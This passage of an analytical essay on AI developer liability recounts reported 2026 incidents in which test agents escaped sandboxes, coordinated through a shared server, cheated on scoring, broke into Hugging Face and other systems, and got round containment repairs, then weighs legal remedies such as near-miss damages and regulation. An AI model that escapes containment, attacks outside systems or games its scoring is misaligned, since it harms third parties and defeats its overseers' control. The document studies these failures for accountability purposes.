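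The owner also has to find the near miss. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. An agent did the search and overlooked some of the records, and a fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

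Three cases in 141,000 records is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither rate is a good estimate of the next model's risk. All four cases came from tests run by one outside company, which had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet, so the danger was concentrated in a situation that Anthropic did not know it was creating.

Anthropic responded as Hanson would expect, by improving its containment, its monitoring and its rules for outside testers. It also identified two faults in the models: a habit of reasoning towards a preferred conclusion and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models. It therefore knew about them before the incidents, but had not prevented them from causing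 harm.

People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked NASA staff and students to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. Participants rated the manager about as highly when luck alone had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong, and much lower when the mission failed. Owners might take near misses more seriously if they had to pay extra damages for them.

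The speed of AI progress matters because owners need time to find, understand and correct faults. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by then it was running more capable models. If AI keeps improving at the steady rate METR saw in June, an owner who misses one warning will probably get another while the system is still weak enough to correct. After a sudden jump in ability, the first failure the owner notices could be irreversible.

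## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI owned the agents, could almost certainly afford to pay for the harm, and had more than six weeks' warning. An owner's incentives to keep its systems under control should have worked at least as well here as anywhere else in AI.

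### From the first signs to the shutdown

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so the results would show the models' full abilities. The dates in the table come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

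| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for each other on a shared server, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed, but nobody shut the agents down |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | Staff looked into an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Kept the server so busy that it failed | Took the server offline, made repairs and resumed testing |
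| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–21 July | Gained administrator rights over a group of OpenAI's research computers | Investigated an alert on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed this on 21 July |
| 23–29 July | | Shut down the research models in stages |

The May incidents happened during training. Some agents' tasks required files they could not access, and one of these agents left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Within two weeks, the agents were using the server as a message board.

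The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise that this message board existed or why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Other staff had seen it in May, and the people who answered the June alert had identified it. The July repairs blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and happened to wipe the board. The day after testing resumed, agents were back on the internet through a different weakness that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about.

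In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reconstruct what the agents did next. They count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

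Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, though the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised and joined in anyway, while others refused.

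Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called again. Hugging Face reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might therefore have traced the attack even if OpenAI had kept quiet.

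OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alert but did not shut down the research models until 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### What the investigations did not cover

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

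Greenblatt's (2026) summary lists what the agreement with OpenAI excluded from the inquiry: the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The inquiry also left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI. It therefore gives no outside judgement on the decisions of 27 June and 7 July to let the tests continue, which matter most for judging OpenAI's incentives. OpenAI's technical report covers those dates, but the company published it before it had finished reviewing how its staff responded.

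OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside report. The researchers say that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also say they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their findings. Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to be gentle with it, and the researchers deserve credit for disclosing theirs.

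### Who bore the costs

| | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Rebuilt a group of research computers and removed the shared server from its test system | Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers and replaced credentials |
| Data | Agents reached internal credentials, but no customer data | Agents copied four private code repositories and some private data |
| Work | Delayed research, redesigned its sandboxes and added monitoring | Hugging Face investigated the attack, and its users had to check their accounts |
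| Dealings with government | Senate, federal and state investigations | None reported |

OpenAI's largest loss was probably time. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

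The breach was only one reason for this pause. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, a level at which it had promised in its voluntary safety policy to halt development. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that some safety experts suggested the models behind the breach might have reached the same level.

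A second pause followed a separate incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The kill switch also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Training had resumed by 24 October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause did not result from the July breach, but it shows that the summer's repairs had not closed every route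 to the internet.

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without a live internet connection. It used its strongest models to attack the new defences, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

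OpenAI writes that the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but has not given a dollar figure. No public figures show a loss of customers, revenue or market value. The breach did not interrupt OpenAI's products or expose its customers' data, so most customers had no selfish reason to leave. The company later released Astra.

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It still had to work through more than 17,000 recorded events to understand what had happened. Commercial AI services blocked much of the material its investigators needed to examine, so the investigators ran an openly published model on the company's own computers. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys that let software into an account. No one has published an estimate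 of the total cost.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. One victim was a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the agents used that customer's application as a base for the attack. JFrog, which makes the software on OpenAI's shared server, had to fix the flaws the agents had found in it. Some of the account holders had left their credentials in public places, so they could easily have protected themselves. Hugging Face had less chance to do so, because the agents also exploited flaws in its systems that it did not know about.

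### No lawsuit from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose in July not to sue and asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power. There is no public sign that OpenAI has provided it or that Hugging Face has since decided to sue. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to a programme that offers its models to security teams. Delangue thanked OpenAI for its cooperation in a statement that OpenAI published with its first account of the breach.

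A business in Hugging Face's position might have good reasons not to sue. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face and publishes data on its platform, so a long case could cost Hugging Face more in lost cooperation than it won in damages. The other victims probably lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. These choices are sensible for each victim, but together they mean a developer can expect to pay for only part of the harm its agents do. Yet Hugging Face would have had better evidence than most people harmed by AI, because OpenAI has published the dates on which its staff saw the warnings.

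Governments have been less forgiving. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general, and separate action by the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. These inquiries were still open in early November, and none seems to have produced a fine since. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October are not seeking compensation for Hugging Face.

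### Which incentives acted, and when

OpenAI responded fastest when the agents damaged something of its own. In May and June they broke the rules of their tests without disrupting anyone, and the work continued. In July they knocked out a server that OpenAI's research used, and OpenAI took it offline within a day. The alert that exposed the affair was also about an attack on OpenAI's computers, and it came six days after the main intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. An owner that considered only its own interests would behave this way. But the pattern could also arise because a company's monitoring tools normally cover its own network, and four or five episodes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

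Commercial pressure had made OpenAI's products safer, but not these tests. After the breach, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when it added the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had left them out because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

That reason does not explain the lack of monitoring. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and it ran them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, which it considered riskier. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors would not have spoiled the measurement, because the agents could still have tried anything until someone intervened.

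The monitors are expensive, however. OpenAI puts their cost at roughly 20 per cent of the cost of the computing they monitor. If a developer spends $50 million a year on computing for tests like these, monitoring them costs $10 million. Suppose monitoring would prevent a breach that otherwise has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, and that would cost the developer $100 million and outsiders $300 million. Monitoring is then worth $20 million a year to everyone together but only $5 million to the developer, so the developer does without it.

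OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. The developer in the example would make the same change if it raised its estimate of the risk from 5 to 20 per cent, even if it still ignored outsiders. It would also make the change if it thought the next breach would cost it $300 million, because investigators and the public would be less patient the second time. OpenAI's change of policy fits both explanations. The first is more hopeful, because it means OpenAI had misjudged the danger and has learned from the mistake. If the second is right, OpenAI will stay careful only as long as outsiders keep up the pressure.

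OpenAI employees who saw the danger could not get the tests stopped. The message from the team that noticed the agents in May did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. Two employees had also warned about weak monitoring, but executives told them that tests had to move fast. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must hear about an incident and who can stop a run. It later dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make staff less willing to use those rules.

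The executives' answer suggests that competition was working against caution before the breach. Competition also did little to encourage caution afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI was slowing down while a close rival carried on, which makes a long pause a competitive disadvantage.

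There is no sign that the threat of a lawsuit affected how OpenAI ran the tests, or that an insurer had inspected them. OpenAI's account mentions outside lawyers only as part of the response to the breach. Government pressure also came after the breach. No regulator or legislator could act on the warnings of May and June, because OpenAI had not made them public.

### Correction or mismanagement

Hanson's argument fits much of what happened from late July onwards. OpenAI shut down a valuable research model, delayed its work and paid for new defences without a court order. It published a long and unflattering account of its failure and called the breach a "warning shot". The damage to outsiders was limited, and Hugging Face could repair it. Hanson also expected working systems to give concrete signs of trouble before it was too late to act, and in this case there were several.

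Nguyen and colleagues read the same events as a series of ordinary management failures. They count 64 days from the first sighting on 26 May to the shutdown of the last research model on 29 July, and point out that OpenAI had several chances to stop in that time. They object to calling the agents "rogue", because people at OpenAI set the agents' goals, loosened the restrictions and decided to resume the tests. They warn that an investigation that begins with the models' strange behaviour could end up making excuses for the company. They want investigators to begin with what managers knew and decided, as they would after an industrial accident.

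The record from before the breach supports them. On 27 June the staff on call knew that agents were using a server in ways nobody had intended, and they could have ended the test. OpenAI chose not to stop the agents, so it had not yet lost control of them.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI tried to correct the agents' behaviour without ending the tests, and the agents got round the repairs within two days. In September, an agent escaped from a system that OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening. Stopping the tests would have worked, since the agents ran on OpenAI's computers. But a company that wants to use its agents needs to be able to control them without switching them off.

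The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Hanson never claimed that owners make no mistakes, and he expects outsiders to respond to harm through law and politics, as Nguyen and colleagues are asking them to do. They disagree about his conclusion that outsiders need not pay much attention to how an organisation manages itself. Before 11 July, Hugging Face could not have shunned OpenAI or demanded better monitoring, because it had no way to know that OpenAI's agents had been escaping since May. All the evidence that would have justified a complaint was inside OpenAI, and the people who had seen it had not suffered the harm and could not stop the tests.

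OpenAI responded better to the September escape than it had in June. It stopped the run and then extended the pause to its other leading models, although the agent had done far less damage than in June. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. By then, the Hugging Face breach had made any further escape much more embarrassing, and several governments were watching.

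## Legal changes meant to restore the incentive

Ordinary damages give a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts. Some writers want the law to charge companies for this risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Others would put more of the owners' money at stake, or have a regulator set the precautions.

### Hanson's charge for near misses

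Hanson considers an intelligence explosion very unlikely, but he wants a policy that would do a lot of good if he is wrong and cost little if he is right. In *Foom Liability*, on Overcoming Bias, he reasons that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, such as an AI system that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would also work harder to prevent the disaster. He proposes damages of

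D = (M + H) × F^N.

D is what the owner owes and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier above one, and lawmakers would choose both. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

1. The system was improving itself.
2. It acted as an agent.
3. It had a wide scope of tasks.
4. It intentionally deceived people.
5. Its owner was negligent in monitoring it.
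6. Its values changed greatly.
7. It fought its owner for control of itself.
8. It stole property from someone other than its owner.

Suppose an AI agent does $10 million of harm, four of the conditions apply, M is $1 million and F is 2. The owner would owe $11 million × 2⁴, or $176 million. The owner would owe $11 million if none of the conditions applied and $2.8 billion if all eight did. Because of M, the owner would owe about $16 million for an incident that met four conditions even if it did almost no harm.

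Hanson would make this liability strict because courts cannot easily judge how much care is enough. He would also require insurance so that owners could pay damages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than Hanson about an intelligence explosion, said the rule might help if it applied worldwide.

But people may disagree about N. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's systems were agents, they had a wide range of abilities, they took credentials and data, and OpenAI's monitoring was arguably negligent, which makes four conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents also deceived anyone, or fought OpenAI for control when they got round its repairs. If the harm was $5 million, the award would be $96 million with four conditions and $384 million with six. In his interview with AXRP, Gabriel Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree, and that a formula that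 weights them equally matches the real risk only roughly.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil would award punitive damages, which are damages above the harm actually done, based on an estimate of the risk itself. In his example, an AI system has trouble recruiting people for a trial of a risky drug, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system also created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the participants, this gives each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

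The developer in this example pays for the whole risk only if a lawsuit like this one was certain. Suppose another system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion, and only a 1-in-100 chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. The court would have to award $100 billion after the near miss for the developer to expect to pay $1 billion. If it awarded $1 billion, the developer would expect to pay only $10 million.

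Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

Here N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. If the near miss does $10 million of harm to one plaintiff, C_T is 1 per cent of that, or $100,000, and the formula gives an award of $100 billion. But Weil also suggests that a court could estimate C_T from the harm the system has actually done, which would make C_T $10 million and reduce the award to $1 billion. A law based on the formula would therefore have to define C_T carefully.

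E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the injury also halves that risk, and 0.2 if halving the injury reduces the risk by only 10 per cent. E_A is the average for all the compensable harms. Suppose half of a system's compensable harm comes from deception, with an E_P of 1, and half from bad cooking advice, with an E_P of 0. E_A is then 0.5, so victims of deception receive twice the basic award and victims of the cooking advice receive nothing extra.

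### Awards that companies cannot pay

An award of $100 billion would bankrupt most AI developers. It would take about two-thirds of the money Anthropic had available at the end of September 2026. Weil told AXRP that the largest insurance policies cover about $10 billion. The table shows what a company with $20 billion would expect to pay for creating $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Most the company can pay | Expected payment |
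|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $20 billion | $200 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $20 billion | $20 million |

Charging for near misses therefore works only if near misses are common enough for the company to afford the award. Hanson's formula has the same limit. In the example with $10 million of harm and four conditions, F would have to be about 9.8 for the award to reach $100 billion. An incident that met all eight conditions would then cost more than $900 trillion.

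A company might also prevent only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. Weil's formula is designed to discourage this by raising the award as near misses become less likely. If a company halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the award doubles and the company expects to pay as much as before. This deterrent fails once the award exceeds what the company has. The company with $20 billion would save $100 million by reducing the chance of a near miss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil acknowledges that a company could also escape punitive damages by preventing every accident for which victims could claim compensation.

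### Juries, warnings and plaintiffs

Juries would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil suggests that expert testers could list the ways a system might cause one, then estimate whether the system is capable of each and whether it would do it. The jury would ask what a reasonable developer should have estimated before release.

Experts disagree widely about these probabilities, and METR could not measure how much Anthropic's safeguards reduced the risk from its models. Weil replies that a regulator needs the same estimate, has to make it earlier, and must also know which precautions to require. A jury has at least seen how the system failed. He adds that juries' mistakes do little damage if they are not biased in one direction. That is true only if companies can pay the awards that are too high. If the right award is $10 billion and juries are equally likely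 to choose $1 billion or $19 billion, a company with $10 billion pays $5.5 billion on average.

Weil accepts that his scheme would not prevent catastrophes that come without a near miss, and some might. He points out that the scheme doesn't need many near misses, because developers only have to expect that one is likely. If the law were clear in advance, they might be so careful that nobody ever had to pay. The incidents of 2026 support him so far, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers without causing a catastrophe. However, more capable systems might be better at avoiding small failures.

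Both proposals also work only if a victim sues. Hugging Face decided not to sue, but might have if it could have received $176 million for $10 million of harm. Hanson later suggested paying most of the extra money to a much wider group than the victims. That would avoid giving a few victims a windfall, but would also remove much of their reason to sue.

A victim may not have a claim. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging it. The company spends a lot of money investigating and protecting itself, but American negligence law does not let it recover the cost. Ramakrishnan thinks courts may need to create a new duty for such cases. He also proposes that when a model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, the victim should be able to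 take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which a victim of an AI accident could rarely prove. The Constitution also limits their size, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's drug trial and about 17 to 1 in the $176 million example. Weil doesn't expect judges to change these rules on their own. A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice, and he thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair warning.

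### Minimum assets and bonds

The law could instead require companies to have enough money to pay for more of the harm they might do. In the example of the risky AI release, a company with $300 million spends $5.42 million on precaution and has a 0.67 per cent chance of failure. If the law required $600 million, the owners would have to invest another $300 million or give up the release. If they invested, they would have more to lose, so the company would spend $6.80 million on precaution and its chance of failure would fall to 0.33 per cent.

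Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, focuses on those who cannot meet the requirement. In the same example, the release costs a start-up with $100 million only $5.22 million on average, but its average total cost to everyone, including the start-up, is $23.22 million. If the release would earn $10 million, the start-up goes ahead, and a rule that stops it saves $13.22 million. If the release would earn $30 million, the same rule prevents a release worth $6.78 million more than it costs, even though the start-up takes too little care.

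In Shavell's model, the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm an accident could cause. Companies that could pay for almost all the harm already make nearly the right choices, so excluding them prevents very little harm and loses some useful work. Shavell also finds that compulsory insurance works better than an asset requirement if insurers can see how careful their customers are.

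Owners might get round an asset requirement by borrowing against the company's assets and paying themselves the cash. A bond prevents this, because the company deposits money that it cannot spend or pledge to anyone else. If the deposit earns 4 per cent a year and the company could earn 10 per cent by investing the money in its business, a $300 million bond costs it $18 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford that, but a start-up with $50 million could not post the bond. Governments also tend to set bonds too low, as Texas did for its drillers.

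### Making shareholders pay

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a larger change. If a company could not fully compensate the people it had injured, its shareholders would pay the rest in proportion to their shares. Shareholders would still owe nothing to the company's lenders, who chose to do business with it.

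Suppose the company with $300 million releases its system and it fails. The company loses $100 million and can pay outsiders only $200 million of the $900 million they are owed. Under the rule, its shareholders must pay the other $700 million, so someone with 1 per cent of the shares loses a $3 million investment and owes another $7 million. Because the owners together have $1 billion at stake, they want the company to spend the full $7.82 million on precaution. The rule would also stop a parent company from avoiding liability by using a subsidiary with few assets, because the parent is a shareholder.

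Shareholders who heard about an accident early might sell their shares to people with no assets to seize. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore proposed holding liable whoever owned the shares when victims first filed claims, or when managers first realised that claims were very likely. Joseph Grundfest replied in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that shares would move in advance to investors whom American courts could not reach.

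American banks offer some evidence that such a rule can work. Until the 1930s, many bank shareholders could be made to pay an extra sum, up to the face value of their shares, if the bank failed. Richard Grossman found in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) that state banks under this rule took less risk in normal times, but not during widespread financial distress.

The rule would be hard on small firms. A pension fund can spread its money over hundreds of companies, but a founder might lose a house as well as a business, so some would give up useful projects. Shareholders could not pay for the largest disasters either. After $10 trillion of harm, someone with $1,000 of Anthropic shares would owe about $6,500, and the same disaster might have destroyed their savings.

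### Lawsuits or rules in advance

A safety regulator can require precautions before an accident happens, so regulation does not depend on what a company could pay afterwards. The table applies Shavell's four criteria for choosing between liability and regulation to frontier AI.

| Question | Answer for frontier AI | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Developers know much more than governments, though they cannot measure rare failures well | Liability |
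| Could the injurer pay in full? | Rich developers could pay for most accidents, but nobody could pay for a catastrophe | Regulation, for catastrophes |
| Might the injurer escape a lawsuit? | Often, because agents can be hard to trace and many victims lose too little to sue | Regulation |
| What does each method cost to run? | Lawsuits cost little until harm occurs, but a regulator would have only a few developers to inspect | Neither clearly |

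These answers favour liability for ordinary accidents and regulation for catastrophes. Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and injurers may not be sued or may be unable to pay. Suppose a regulator underestimates the danger in the release example and requires every company to spend at least $6 million on precaution. A company with $300 million raises its spending from $5.42 million to $6 million. A company with $1 billion still spends $7.82 million because of its liability, which partly corrects the regulator's mistake.

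### Which should lead

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that regulation should be the main tool, with lawsuits covering what it misses. Victims may not know that an AI system was involved in their loss, cases can take years, and courts struggle to put a value on harms such as interference in an election. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that the developer most confident in its model will be the most willing to release it, and may be wrong. The threat of damages does little to restrain a developer that expects no accident, but that developer would still have to follow a safety rule.

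Weil replied that liability should be the main tool, because it encourages developers to look for better precautions. A regulator can require established precautions, but he expects developers to take most of those anyway if they have to pay for harm. He would also require developers to carry insurance, so that an overconfident developer would have to convince a more cautious insurer that its system was safe.

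Weil would not rule out regulation. He told AXRP that a licensing agency could decide how much insurance a system needs instead of simply approving or banning it. He also wants any safety law to state that it does not replace liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues are similarly wary of giving immunity from lawsuits to every developer that follows the rules, because that would give developers less reason to do more than the rules require.

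In *The limits of liability*, Weil also accepts that even with liability, a company has too little reason to pay for safety research, because it cannot easily stop its rivals from using a better method it discovers. He suggests prizes and subsidies. Another problem is that developers might move to countries with weaker liability, where it would be hard to collect damages from them without a treaty.

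Ramakrishnan has since made a stronger argument for putting regulation first. Liability discourages the research that governments most need, because a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that victims can use against it. The proposals to charge for near misses would make this worse. If a developer discovered its own near miss before anyone else did, it could avoid a $100 billion charge by hiding it. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach within two days of making the connection, but it might have hesitated if the announcement could have cost it billions.

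Ramakrishnan considers extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm, report it or hire independent evaluators. He also considers making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had no such evaluators. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and let independent people check that they do. His argument is stronger than Weil's on this point, because Weil's scheme depends on people finding out about near misses, and damages alone give developers a reason to keep them secret.

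### What the law required in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). New York has already opened a registration site for developers, and an Illinois law will also take effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

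The last row of the table shows how long Anthropic took to bring in as much money as the maximum penalty, based on its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

| | EU | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties for the largest developers | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks and secure the models | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Register, publish a safety framework and model reports, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
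| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Time Anthropic takes to earn it | 11 days | 8 minutes | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |

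The European fine could matter to a large developer, since 3 per cent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate is about $2 billion. The American penalties are too small to change much by themselves. If monitoring its tests costs a developer $10 million a year, paying a single $1 million fine is cheaper. Lawmakers in both states had considered larger fines. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut that state's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and an earlier version of New York's law, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), also allowed $10 million.

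The laws may have a larger effect through lawsuits than through fines, because judges often treat a breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, and the damages could far exceed the fines. California can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little.

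AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. But the American laws are weakest at revealing near misses. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that under New York's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. California's law has a similar condition. If agents escaped and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident would not meet these conditions, though the developer might still have to report it if the agents had deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

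New York also exempts the reports from its public records law. Officials would learn about an incident within three days, but customers, investors and possible victims might never learn about it. The state's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That unit may be the only outside body able to put pressure on the developer over incidents that stay secret.
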